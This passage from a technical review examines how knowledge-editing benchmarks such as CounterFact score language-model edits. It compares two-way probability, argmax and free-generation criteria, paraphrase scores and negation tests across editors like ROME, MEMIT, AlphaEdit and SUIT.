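Both ES and EM depend on the true object as much as on the new one, so an editor can improve them without making the new answer any more likely. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a measure that leaves the true object out. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability, divided by the largest rise that was possible:

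rewrite score = (P_after(o*) − P_before(o*)) / (1 − P_before(o*))

The score is 0 if the edit changes nothing, 1 if the new object becomes certain, and negative if the new object becomes less probable. The division is meant to make records with different starting probabilities comparable. A rise from 0.50 to 0.90 is 80% of the largest possible rise, so it scores 0.80, while an equal rise from 0.02 to 0.42 scores 0.41. On CounterFact, the new object's probability usually starts near zero, so the score is close to the plain rise in probability.

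Four possible edits of the Eiffel Tower's location show where the measures give different results. Before each edit, the model assigns "Rome" a probability of 0.02 and "Paris" a probability of 0.60.

| Edit | Rome after | Paris after | ES rule | Gap | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | Pass | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | Pass | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | Fail | −0.05 | 0.44 |
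| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | Pass | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Edit D passes even though it only suppresses "Paris" and puts no other fact in its place. Edit C fails, although with sampling the model would write "Rome" more than ten times as often after edit C as after edit B. EM also ranks B slightly above C. Only the rewrite score ranks C above B, as someone who wanted the model to answer "Rome" would.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better in the layer where a fact appears to be stored, according to Causal Tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to choose ROME's layer. They needed a graded measure because they were comparing individual facts, and a measure that nearly every edit passes would have shown almost no differences between them. Across 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between ROME's rewrite score at layer 6 and the tracing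 effect there.

The graded measure was close to its ceiling too. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its default, which fits the EM of 99.4 Meng and colleagues found on GPT-J. It was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When Hase and colleagues pooled the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Much of that 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. Scores this close to 100% leave little variation for any predictor to explain. The finding that tracing does not predict success may still be right, and Hase and colleagues report that it held with other editors and measures.

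### Reasons to keep the comparison

The two-way rule takes little compute. A full record has 13 edit, paraphrase and neighbourhood prompts, so scoring two answers on each requires only 26 short sequences. The model only processes existing text, which is much faster than writing new text token by token. The result is also the same on every run, whereas sampled text varies.

The efficacy score also needs no text matching. A program that searches generated text for "Rome" must handle "the Italian capital", which expresses the right answer in other words, and "unlike the monuments of Rome", which contains the word but not the claim. Any rule for such cases will make some mistakes. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed strings avoids this problem, although it also gives no credit for a synonym.

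Comparing the two probabilities can also detect a change of preference when some other word remains the most probable. Suppose that after "Percy Snow, the" an unedited model gives "former" a probability of 0.30, "linebacker" 0.05 and "goaltender" almost nothing. If an edit leaves "former" at 0.30 but lowers "linebacker" to 0.01 and raises "goaltender" to 0.06, the model has moved towards the new fact and may well go on to write "the former goaltender". A rule based only on the most probable next token would count this edit as a failure. This is a strong reason to compare the probabilities for open-ended prompts like this one, but a weaker reason for "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", where a place name is the natural next word and its absence is a bad sign.

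Comparing two answers of the same type also offers some protection against a false success. An edit might simply make the model more likely to name cities. If it tripled the probability of every city, "Rome" might go from 0.02 to 0.06 and "Paris" from 0.20 to 0.60. The rewrite score would be slightly positive, at 0.04, even though the model had learned nothing about Rome. The edit would fail under the ES rule because "Paris" would still be more probable than "Rome".

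These advantages matter most to researchers who want to know whether changing certain weights affects a stored fact, which was the purpose of the ROME paper. They matter less to someone who needs the model to give the new answer. Accordingly, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires an exact token match in its main results and moves the probability comparison to an appendix. Researchers who keep ES can add EM without running the model again, because both use the same two probabilities.

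## Efficacy when the model must produce the new answer

An edit can pass the two-way comparison even though the model never gives the new answer. Two stricter criteria test whether the model produces the new answer. Under the argmax criterion, each token of the new object must be the model's most probable next token. Under the generation criterion, the model continues the prompt for a fixed number of tokens, and the new object must appear somewhere in the generated text.

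### How the three rules are related

Suppose again that an editor tries to change a model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Assume also that "Rome" and "Paris" are one token each and that the model always outputs its most probable token. The table shows four possible outcomes for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in".

| P(Rome) | P(Paris) | Most probable token | Text | Two-way | Argmax | Generation |
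|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | "Rome" | "Rome, not far from the Colosseum" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | "the" | "the centre of Rome" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | "Lyon" | "Lyon, on the banks of the Rhône" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | "Paris" | "Paris and is taller than any tower in Rome" | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A one-token answer that passes the argmax criterion also passes the other two rules, because it is more probable than every other token, including the true object, and is the first thing the model writes. Passing either of the other two rules does not guarantee passing any other. The edit that produces "Lyon" passes the two-way comparison but fails both stricter rules, and the edit that produces "Paris" passes the rule that checks the generated text only because the text mentions Rome later.

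For one-token answers, the two-way pass rate minus the argmax pass rate is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one, but some third token is more probable than both.

When an answer has several tokens, researchers use the argmax criterion in two versions. One requires every token of the answer to be the model's first choice. The other, which EasyEdit reports as efficacy, is the share of the answer's tokens that are the model's first choice. Both use teacher forcing, which means that the correct earlier tokens are supplied during scoring. This does not change the result of the first version, because an edit passes exactly when the model would produce the whole answer by choosing its most probable token at each step. Teacher forcing can change the share, because a model that would write "Ankara" can still get credit for "gow" once it has been given "Glas".

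A longer answer can also pass the argmax criterion and fail the two-way comparison. Suppose the answer has two tokens, each the most likely at its position, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.32, which is lower than the probability of a one-token true object at 0.35. This should be rare, because the later tokens of a name are usually almost certain.

### A ranking that depends on the rule

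Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) applied all three rules to the same editors in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. They drew 2,048 CounterFact records at random and inserted the new facts into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of 16. Their argmax score is the share of correct tokens, and for the generation criterion the models generated 20 tokens per prompt.

Two of the four editors, MEMIT and LoRA, change the model's weights. LoRA trains small additional matrices and adds their product to the existing weights. The in-context editor leaves the weights alone and puts the new statements in front of every prompt. The context-retriever does the same, but with only the four statements that a search model finds closest to the prompt.

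| Model | Rule | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Context-retriever | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Two-way | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.614 |
| GPT-J | Argmax | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.095 |
| GPT-J | Generation | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.200 |
| GPT-2 XL | Two-way | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.745 | 0.766 | 0.596 |
| GPT-2 XL | Argmax | 0.205 | 0.234 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.072 |
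| GPT-2 XL | Generation | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.404 | 0.444 | 0.135 |

On both models, MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under the two-way comparison, last under the argmax criterion and third under the generation criterion. Pohl and colleagues write that it performs worst under both of the stricter criteria, but their tables show this only for argmax. Under generation, LoRA scores about 0.02 lower than MEMIT on each model. This error doesn't affect their main finding that the choice of criterion can change which editor looks best. MEMIT scores higher than both context-based editors under CounterFact's own two-way comparison, but lower than both under the other two criteria.

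Under the two-way comparison, MEMIT leads the context-retriever by 0.066 on GPT-J but by only 0.013 on GPT-2 XL, and the tables give no error margins. Its deficits under the stricter rules are mostly larger than these leads. On GPT-2 XL, for example, it is 0.125 behind the context-retriever under argmax.

Each of these figures pools several types of prompt, so none is an efficacy score in the sense of ES. The sample CounterFact record in the paper's appendix lists a paraphrase prompt, a neighbourhood prompt and an "attribute" prompt. The list ends with an ellipsis, so the pool may also include the edit prompt. Attribute prompts are about other subjects for which the new object is the correct answer. In the sample record, the edit changes Leonardo Balada's place of work from Pittsburgh to Paris, and the attribute prompt is "Salvador Dalí used to work in", with Paris as the expected answer.

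The pooling explains why the unedited GPT-J scores 0.614 under the two-way comparison, although Meng and colleagues found an ES of only 16.3% for it. A model can associate Dalí with Paris, or a Pittsburgh physicist with Pittsburgh, without being edited. Much of each score therefore depends on associations the model already had and whether the editor preserved them.

MEMIT's gain over the unedited GPT-J is similar under all three rules, at 0.25 for the two-way comparison, 0.22 for argmax and 0.26 for generation. The ranking changes because the other editors gain more under the two stricter rules than under the two-way comparison. The in-context editor's gain, for example, rises from 0.18 to 0.30 under argmax and 0.31 under generation.

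One possible reason is that the editing methods also show the model what form the answer should take, which has little to do with how well the edits worked. The in-context editor puts up to 16 short factual sentences before each prompt. After a sentence such as "Leonardo Balada found employment in Paris", the model may be more likely to continue the next prompt directly with a city instead of "the" or "a". This would raise the argmax score on every type of prompt, including those about facts that the edit should leave alone. LoRA, which trains on the new statements for 20 passes, could have the same effect. The two-way comparison would hardly change, because both cities become more probable together. Pohl and colleagues don't report the prompt types separately, so their scores can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

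They describe the study as preliminary, since it covers only a few editors and two small models. It is good evidence that the rule can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence that MEMIT is worse than the other editors at making a model give the new answer.

### The same edits under both rules

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) avoids the pooling problem by reporting efficacy separately from the other scores. The paper introduces an editor of the same name that confines each change to a few directions in the model's internal representations. Park, Kim and Jo inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts in successive batches into Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), GPT-J and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Their main results use the all-or-nothing argmax criterion, which they call "generation-based", and an appendix gives the two-way comparison.

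The evaluation kept only facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. The true object is therefore the model's top prediction at the start, so the unedited baseline is 0% under both rules. The filter should also remove open-ended prompts such as "Percy Snow, the", for which the argmax criterion is unfair.

The table compares the two-way scores with the argmax scores for batches of 100. Besides SUIT, it includes PMET and AlphaEdit, two editors that use the same general approach as MEMIT. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

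| Editor | Llama 3, two-way | Llama 3, argmax | Gap | GPT-J, two-way | GPT-J, argmax | Gap | Qwen2.5, two-way | Qwen2.5, argmax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT+L | 93.0 | 9.9 | 83.1 | 91.1 | 64.9 | 26.2 | 82.3 | 47.9 | 34.4 |
| MEND | 52.7 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 54.0 |
| MEMIT | 90.8 | 76.2 | 14.6 | 97.9 | 92.0 | 5.9 | 92.2 | 83.0 | 9.2 |
| PMET | 82.7 | 56.6 | 26.1 | 93.7 | 84.6 | 9.1 | 85.8 | 67.5 | 18.3 |
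| AlphaEdit | 99.7 | 97.3 | 2.4 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 2.1 |
| SUIT | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.8 |

The paper does not state the batch size for the two-way scores, but it is very probably also 100. With smaller batches, MEMIT's argmax score on Llama 3 fell to zero, and a model with that score would be unlikely to reach 90.8% on the two-way comparison.

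The ranking of these six editors changes less than their scores do. On Llama 3, FT+L falls from third place to fifth, behind MEMIT and PMET. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit and SUIT swap the top two places, but they are within a percentage point of each other under both rules. On Qwen2.5, the ranking stays the same. The two-way comparison therefore ranks most of these editors correctly but greatly overstates how often some of them produce the new answer.

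A large gap can have more than one cause. FT+L and MEND damaged the model, lowering Llama 3's average score on six general language tests from 63.4 to 6.2 and 0.0, respectively. MEND's two-way scores of 46% to 54% are around chance level, so they are not evidence that its edits succeeded.

NSE, an editor designed for long series of edits, shows a different pattern. On Llama 3 it scored 83.7% under the two-way comparison but only 1.4% under argmax, and on GPT-J it scored 88.5% and 0.8%. The edited Llama 3 still worked, with its average on the general tests falling only from 62.3 to 60.9. The edits had lowered the true object's probability without making the new object the most probable answer, so some third answer must have ranked first in more than 80% of records. Under the two-way comparison, NSE also beat PRUNE, another editor for long series, which scored 76.5% on Llama 3 and 87.2% on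 GPT-J. Under argmax, PRUNE scored 43.3% and 51.8%, far ahead of NSE.

The gap also grew with the number of edits, because the two-way score fell about a quarter as much as the argmax score. Between 1,000 and 5,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's two-way score fell by 2.1 points to 97.6%, while its argmax score fell by 7.6 points to 89.7%. SUIT's scores fell by 1.0 and 3.9 points, respectively.

In the paper's Qwen2.5 results, the rows for the fine-tuning variant FT-W are identical to those for FT+L, probably because of a copying error. SUIT's argmax scores also differ by up to 0.6 points between two tables that should agree. Neither problem could explain gaps of 50 or 80 points.

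Gaps of this size also appear when the model generates text freely. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counted an edit as successful only if the next 50 tokens contained the new object and not the true one. With 1,000 edits to Llama 3, MEND scored 51.5% under the two-way comparison and 1.8% under this rule. IKE, which edits through the prompt, scored 68.8% and 0.4%.

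The two prompt-based editors that Pohl and colleagues tested did best under the generation criterion, so IKE's result does not show that such editors in general fail to produce the new answer. But Pohl and colleagues made these edits in batches of 16, and 1,000 statements may not fit into a prompt. When they tested 2,048 edits, the in-context editor's two-way score on GPT-J fell to 0.581, below the unedited model's 0.614.

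A strict rule does not always produce low scores. Park, Choi and colleagues reported 90.9% for MEMIT on Llama 3 under the 50-token rule, compared with the 76.2% that Park, Kim and Jo reported under argmax in the SUIT paper. The first group had searched for the best layers and edited only one of them, whereas the second edited five layers in ten successive batches. An editor's settings can evidently affect the score as much as the rule does.

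### Errors of the stricter rules

The argmax criterion does not measure what the model writes after the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editors on three models with 10,000 CounterFact records, making one edit at a time. The average share of correct tokens was 0.965 under teacher forcing. They then added an instruction to the prompt, let each model write until it stopped naturally, and had another language model judge the answer. The average fell to 0.557.

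The drop varied greatly between editors. ROME still scored between 0.836 and 0.877 on the three models. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory module, fell from at least 0.998 to at most 0.013. Yang and colleagues explain that models edited with GRACE mostly gave the right answer first and then added false information, so someone who needed only a name would count many of these edits as successful. The prompt, the stopping rule and the scoring method all changed together, so the fall from 0.965 to 0.557 doesn't measure the effect of teacher forcing alone.

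The generation criterion has the opposite weakness, because it can give credit for text unrelated to the question. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the prompt is "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer is Rome. The model writes that he worked in the Italian Parliament for over 30 years, describes his political offices, and then says he was born in Rome. The program finds "Rome" and records a success, although the text mentions it only as his birthplace.

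Pohl and colleagues measured how common such errors are by having people rate 200 examples from four datasets. The raters judged whether the first answer in each text was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the program's matches at different text lengths, up to 64 tokens. The program rarely missed a correct answer once the text was at least 10 tokens long. False matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens, because the expected word is more likely to appear by accident in a longer text. The context-retriever seemed to improve on the in-context editor as the text got longer, but probably only because it had more false matches.

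On the CounterFact examples, the program, a simple text search, agreed with the human raters in 91.7% of cases at a length of 24 tokens. Of the two language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-32B agreed in 95.5% of cases and the smaller Mistral-7B in 64.7%.

The error rate in ordinary use is probably lower than these figures, because Pohl and colleagues deliberately took 150 of the 200 examples from cases in which the expected answer first appeared in the second half of the text, where false matches are most likely. Their main comparison also used only 20 tokens. Still, an error rate of a few percent is larger than the 0.02 difference between MEMIT and LoRA under the generation criterion, so the order of those two is uncertain. MEMIT trails the context-retriever by 0.131 on GPT-2 XL, so their order is much more certain.

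Exact matching can also mark correct answers as failures. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, a 2026 paper on surface compliance, points out that it is sensitive to synonyms and formatting. Pohl and colleagues describe a case where the expected answer is "lithium" and the model's reply begins with "Lithium". Their program ignored the capitalized word and recorded a success only when the lower-case form appeared later.

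The argmax criterion is even stricter, because the answer must come immediately. This is a serious problem on zsRE, where the prompts are questions and models often reply in full sentences. Park, Kim and Jo found that Llama 3's replies to zsRE questions began with "the" 4,902 times. When they kept only the records for which the unedited model gave the dataset's exact answers, including those to the neighbourhood prompts, 144 of 19,086 remained. The problem is smaller on CounterFact, because its prompts are unfinished sentences and most lead directly to the object.

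Park, Choi and colleagues forbade the true object in the model's output, which removes some false successes but creates false failures. In one of their examples, the edit was meant to change Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model continues "The mother tongue of Jalil Lespert is" with "Dutch" and adds that he has a good understanding of French. The rule counts this as a failure because "French" appears, even though the model gave the new answer and a native speaker of Dutch may well understand French.

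### What "inflated" means

NSE scored 83.7% on Llama 3 in the two-way comparison, which correctly measures how often the new object was more probable than the true one. The model gave the new answer after 1.4% of edits, so the score is inflated if read as the share of edits that produce that answer. Words such as "success" and "efficacy" encourage this misreading.

Readers cannot infer from the two-way score how much it overstates efficacy. On Llama 3, FT+L had a two-way score of 93.0% and MEMIT 90.8%, but their argmax scores were 9.9% and 76.2%, so no single factor can correct published results. The gap tends to be small for strong editors that leave the model intact, and large when the edits are weak or the model has broken down.

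Papers from 2026 still differ in what they report. *MetaKE* (2026), which proposes another editor, describes the two-way comparison as common practice on CounterFact and reasonably interprets it as measuring a shift of probability towards the new fact. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) uses the same rule. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) instead makes free generation a core measure, because one wrong token can make the rest of an answer wrong.

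A model that writes "Rome" every time may still have learned only to associate the word with the Eiffel Tower. Detecting this requires other tests, such as prompts that contain a negation. The argmax criterion checks only whether the model gives the new answer to the edit prompt, but it requires almost no more computation than ES. To score the new object, a program already computes the probability of every possible token at each position, so it can also check whether the correct token is the most probable.

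## The paraphrase score and the effects of templated wording

CounterFact tests generalization with two paraphrase prompts per record, again using the two-way comparison. The Paraphrase Score (PS) is the share of these prompts on which the new object is more probable than the true one. The Paraphrase Magnitude (PM) is the average gap between the two probabilities:

PS = share of paraphrase prompts with P(o*) > P(o^c)

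PM = mean of P(o*) − P(o^c) over the paraphrase prompts

Suppose an edit moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After "Gazi University is headquartered in", the edited model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 0.60 and "Ankara" 0.02. After "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in", it gives them 0.05 and 0.08. "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" for only one of the two prompts, so PS for this record is 50%. The differences in probability are 0.58 and −0.03, which average 0.275, so PM is 27.5.

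### How much an edit weakens when the wording changes

Meng and colleagues obtained the following percentages from single edits.

| Editor | PS, GPT-2 XL | PM, GPT-2 XL | PS, GPT-J | PM, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 24.7 | −5.0 | 18.6 | −7.4 |
| KN | 28.0 | −3.3 | – | – |
| FT+L | 48.7 | 28.9 | 47.9 | 30.4 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 12.2 | 53.6 | 11.0 |
| KE | 75.4 | 14.6 | – | – |
| FT | 87.9 | 46.6 | 96.6 | 71.0 |
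| KE, trained on CounterFact | 95.8 | 59.2 | – | – |
| ROME | 96.4 | 62.7 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 97.0 | 65.6 | – | – |

The paraphrase score (PS) can separate editors with the same efficacy score (ES). On GPT-2 XL, FT+L and MEND both have an ES of 99.1, but FT+L fails on about half of the paraphrases and MEND on about a third.

The paraphrase score (PS) understates how much edits weaken on paraphrased prompts. ROME's pass rate on GPT-2 XL drops only from 100.0 on the edit prompt to 96.4 on paraphrases, but its average gap between the probabilities of the new and original objects drops from 97.9 to 62.7. The gap falls from 98.8 to 46.6 for fine-tuning and from 70.9 to 12.2 for MEND. With an average gap of 12 points, many passes could be cases where neither object is likely.

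The formula 2 × EM − 1, which gives a minimum share of first-choice answers, also works for PM. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it guarantees that the new object is the most probable token on at least 25.4% of paraphrases, compared with 95.8% of edit prompts. For fine-tuning, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The true shares may be much higher, but PS can't show whether they are. Using what appears to be a stricter rule, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports a generality of 46.7% for ROME and 58.3% for fine-tuning on the same model, which reverses their order.

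PS and PM can rank editors differently. MEND has a higher PS than FT+L on both models, but less than half the PM. This is probably because FT+L's edits carry over almost fully to some prompts and hardly at all to others, whereas MEND's shift the probabilities a little on many prompts. Someone who needs the model to give the new answer may well be better off with FT+L, despite its lower PS.

### What the templates contribute

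CounterFact's paraphrases are worded much alike. All three wordings in the Gazi University record contain the university's full name and a form of "headquarter", and they end with "in", so a place name has to follow. An edit can therefore carry over from one wording to another without generalizing much. This similarity probably makes PS higher than it would be with freer rewordings.

One of Meng and colleagues' examples suggests this. They used MEND to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that his expertise was "in the field of medicine", a phrase close to the edited statement. When prompted about his collaborators, the model still described a collaboration with the physicist Henri Becquerel. This single case doesn't show how large the effect is.

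Editors that need training give more systematic evidence. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND and KE on CounterFact records instead of general text, PS on GPT-2 XL rose from 65.4 to 97.0 for MEND and from 75.4 to 95.8 for KE. The training data had the same relations and templates as the test, but not the test records. Familiar wording can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained editors had learned to promote the new object almost everywhere. They also made it more probable on over 90% of neighbourhood prompts.

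Shi and colleagues found similar evidence using an editor that was not trained on CounterFact. They trained MALMEN, an improved version of MEND, on zsRE and then used it to insert 10,000 facts from each dataset into GPT-J. It scored about 98% on the edit prompts of both datasets. On reworded prompts it scored 90.1% on zsRE but only 46.0% on CounterFact, even though CounterFact has the more lenient scoring rule. The datasets differ in other ways, including whether the inserted facts are true, so wording may account for only part of the gap. Still, a PS from an editor trained on CounterFact is not comparable with one from an editor trained on another dataset.

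Individual words in a prompt can also hint at an answer. Meng and colleagues traced which tokens GPT-2 XL relied on for particular predictions. In one case, the model seemed to predict that a musician played the piano largely from the word "performing", and in another it identified the maker of Windows Media Player from the word "Windows". Such hints can favour either the true object or the new one. "Windows" supports the true answer, Microsoft, so it would tend to lower PS after an edit that names another company. "Performing" would raise PS if the new object were the piano and lower it if the piano were the true one. The traces show that such hints exist but not how common they are.

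Some of the wording is awkward. "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" has a grammatical error, and "What does Frank Jakobsen play? They play" refers to one man as "they". Such wording might weaken a model's recall and lower PS, but probably only slightly, because both objects follow the same phrase and much of the disturbance should cancel out in the comparison. The ROME paper does not test corrected versions of these templates.

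Ambiguity has a clearer effect. In record 1178, where Jakobsen plays "pastoral", a paraphrase passes if that word is more probable than the true object, even if its probability reflects the landscape sense of the word rather than the musical one. Such records can raise PS above the share of edits that insert the intended fact. Meng and colleagues discuss this record as a difficult case but do not say how many others are ambiguous.

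These effects make a low PS easier to interpret than a high one. If an edit fails on a prompt that barely differs from the one used to make it, the model has probably learned little more than that one sentence. But an edit with a high PS may still fail on wordings that differ more.

### Unrelated text in front of the prompt

Unrelated text precedes many of the released paraphrases and presumably makes the test harder. Shi and colleagues mention this text but do not report scores without it.

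The unedited baselines give a rough estimate of the added text's effect. The edit prompt and the paraphrases come from the same templates, so without the added text an unedited model should assign the false object a higher probability than the true one equally often on both. But it does so slightly more often on paraphrases. The rates are 24.7% on paraphrases and 22.2% on edit prompts for GPT-2 XL, and 18.6% and 16.3% for GPT-J. Shi and colleagues found 16.0% and 12.9% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The added text is the most likely cause of this two- or three-point difference. If so, it raises the unedited baseline slightly, and the scores in the ROME paper probably come from prompts that include it.

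After an edit, the effect of the text before a paraphrase may depend on the editor, because ROME uses similar text when it makes the edit. To find the key that represents a subject, ROME has the model generate 20 short random texts, puts each in front of the subject's name, and averages the resulting internal states. It also puts random texts in front of the edit prompt when it searches for a value that makes the new object probable. Meng and colleagues did this to make the edit hold in different contexts. JEEP, Shi and colleagues' editor, does the same. FT and FT+L were trained on the edit prompt alone.

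When Meng and colleagues left out the texts in computing the key, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL, which combines ES, PS and the neighbourhood score, was 86.1, compared with 89.2 when they included them. Adding ten longer texts raised the score only to 89.3, and using 60 short ones left it at 89.2.

The drop in the overall score is not broken down by its three component scores. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, we can calculate how far one component would have to fall to account for the whole drop. PS would have to fall from 96.4 to about 86, or the neighbourhood score from 75.4 to about 69. If the whole drop were in PS, much of ROME's lead over fine-tuning in PS would depend on the random texts.

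ROME therefore optimizes its edits with irrelevant text before the prompt, as in the paraphrase test. This similarity may give ROME an advantage over fine-tuning that has little to do with where each method stores a fact. The ROME paper does not show how large that advantage is. A fair test would train FT and FT+L with the same random texts and measure how much their PS rises.

### A bare link from subject to object

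Liu and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that nothing in the procedure used by ROME and related editors encourages the model to use the words between the subject and the object. These editors find the token that most affects the answer, usually the last one in the subject's name, and change the model so that its internal state at that token leads to the new object. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. An edit meant to teach the model that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English might similarly teach it only to produce "English" after "Darrieux".

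CounterFact's probability scores could not detect an edit that responds only to the subject's name. For example, a rule could make "Glasgow" the most probable next word whenever the prompt mentions Gazi University, and otherwise leave the model alone. The rule would then complete "Gazi University was founded by" with "Glasgow". ES and PS would still be 100%, because the edit prompt and both paraphrases contain the university's name. The neighbourhood score would not change, because the neighbourhood prompts are about other organizations.

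This argument holds whether or not real editors behave that way. ROME, at least, partly guards against this behavior. While searching for the new value, it penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Gazi University is a", so an edit that produced "Glasgow" there would incur a large penalty. But the penalty covers only that phrase and does not address negation.

Liu and colleagues tested nine editors of the same general type as MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They inserted 2,000 facts in batches of 100 from each of several datasets, including Multi-CounterFact, the filtered version of CounterFact. They then checked for the new object after prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The new object, "English", is the wrong answer there, so an editor that inserted the fact properly should score close to zero.

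They also reversed the experiment by inserting "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and testing with the ordinary prompt, where "English" should again be rare. Finally, they gave the model the full new statement and asked whether it was true or false.

The table shows their results on Multi-CounterFact. The first three columns for each model count exact matches with the new object, and the fourth is the accuracy on true-or-false questions. Scores should be high in the "plain" and "true/false" columns and low in the other two.

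| Editor | Llama 3, plain | Negated test | Negated edit | True/false | Qwen2.5, plain | Negated test | Negated edit | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 97.4 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 29.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 63.4 | 79.6 | 31.2 |
| EMMET | 97.0 | 76.7 | 84.6 | 46.1 | 87.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 27.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
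| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7 | 66.9 | 75.6 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 65.0 | 28.2 |
| NAMET | 98.4 | 70.2 | 81.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 | 73.0 | 78.5 | 36.3 |
| PMET | 97.0 | 76.0 | 86.4 | 69.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 28.7 |
| PRUNE | 97.8 | 69.4 | 81.6 | 63.8 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 32.7 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 64.2 | 93.5 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 35.2 |

After most edits, the models gave the new object even when the prompt contained "not". They also usually gave it after an edit stating that it was the wrong answer.

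Such failures are unsurprising given how these editors work. A GPT-type model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore has the same effect there in both cases, and only processing at later positions can take the "not" into account. In the reversed experiment, the editor searches for a change that makes "English" probable after "is not". That change also acts at the subject's name, so it is still present when the prompt uses "is".

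Adding "not" to the test prompt lowered the exact-match score by 20 to 31 points on Llama 3 and by 13 to 23 points on Qwen2.5, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the scores differ only marginally between the conditions. Their conclusion is close to correct for the two-way comparison. On Llama 3, the new object was more probable than the true one in 99.2% to 99.6% of cases after plain prompts and in 91.4% to 95.8% after negated ones. CounterFact uses this two-way comparison, so its metric is less sensitive to the problem than exact matching, even with negated prompts added.

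Wiki-Counterfact, another of their datasets of false facts, gives a very different result. On Llama 3, the nine editors scored between 65% and 78% on its plain prompts but only between 4% and 8% on the negated ones. Liu and colleagues write that wrong answers of this kind are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact, but their table shows the opposite for negated test prompts. Their results therefore do not support their statement that every editor collapses on every dataset. The same editing procedure can leave a model that responds to "not", at least on some prompts.

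### What unedited models do with negation

Liu and colleagues do not report how the models handled negated prompts before any edit, so readers cannot tell how much of the failure comes from editing.

Other research suggests that unedited models often fail too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that the models repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. For the edited models in the table, dividing each negated-test score by the plain score gives 68% to 80%. Edited models seem to do somewhat worse, but the prompts and models were different, so the gap between the ranges isn't a reliable measure of how much worse.

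*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that unedited models misjudge negated text. To address this, it used AlphaEdit to insert negated versions of 1,000 statements from the ROME paper's dataset, but this improved results on negated examples only slightly.

Yoon and colleagues also offer an explanation that could apply to edits. When a model reads a negation, it suppresses the answer it would otherwise give. A more confident answer needs stronger suppression, and if the suppression is too weak, the model repeats the answer. Across 1,000 true facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the model gave the right object an average probability of 27.0%. After ROME edits, the PM of 62.7 means that the new object had an average probability of at least 62.7% even on paraphrases. A model that can suppress its original answers may therefore fail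 to suppress the edited ones.

The low scores on Wiki-Counterfact's negated prompts fit this explanation, because the edits there were also less successful on plain prompts and may have been less confident. The explanation fits MEMIT-LTI's result on Qwen2.5 less well, because that editor scored only 65.0% on plain Multi-CounterFact prompts but still 52.2% on negated ones.

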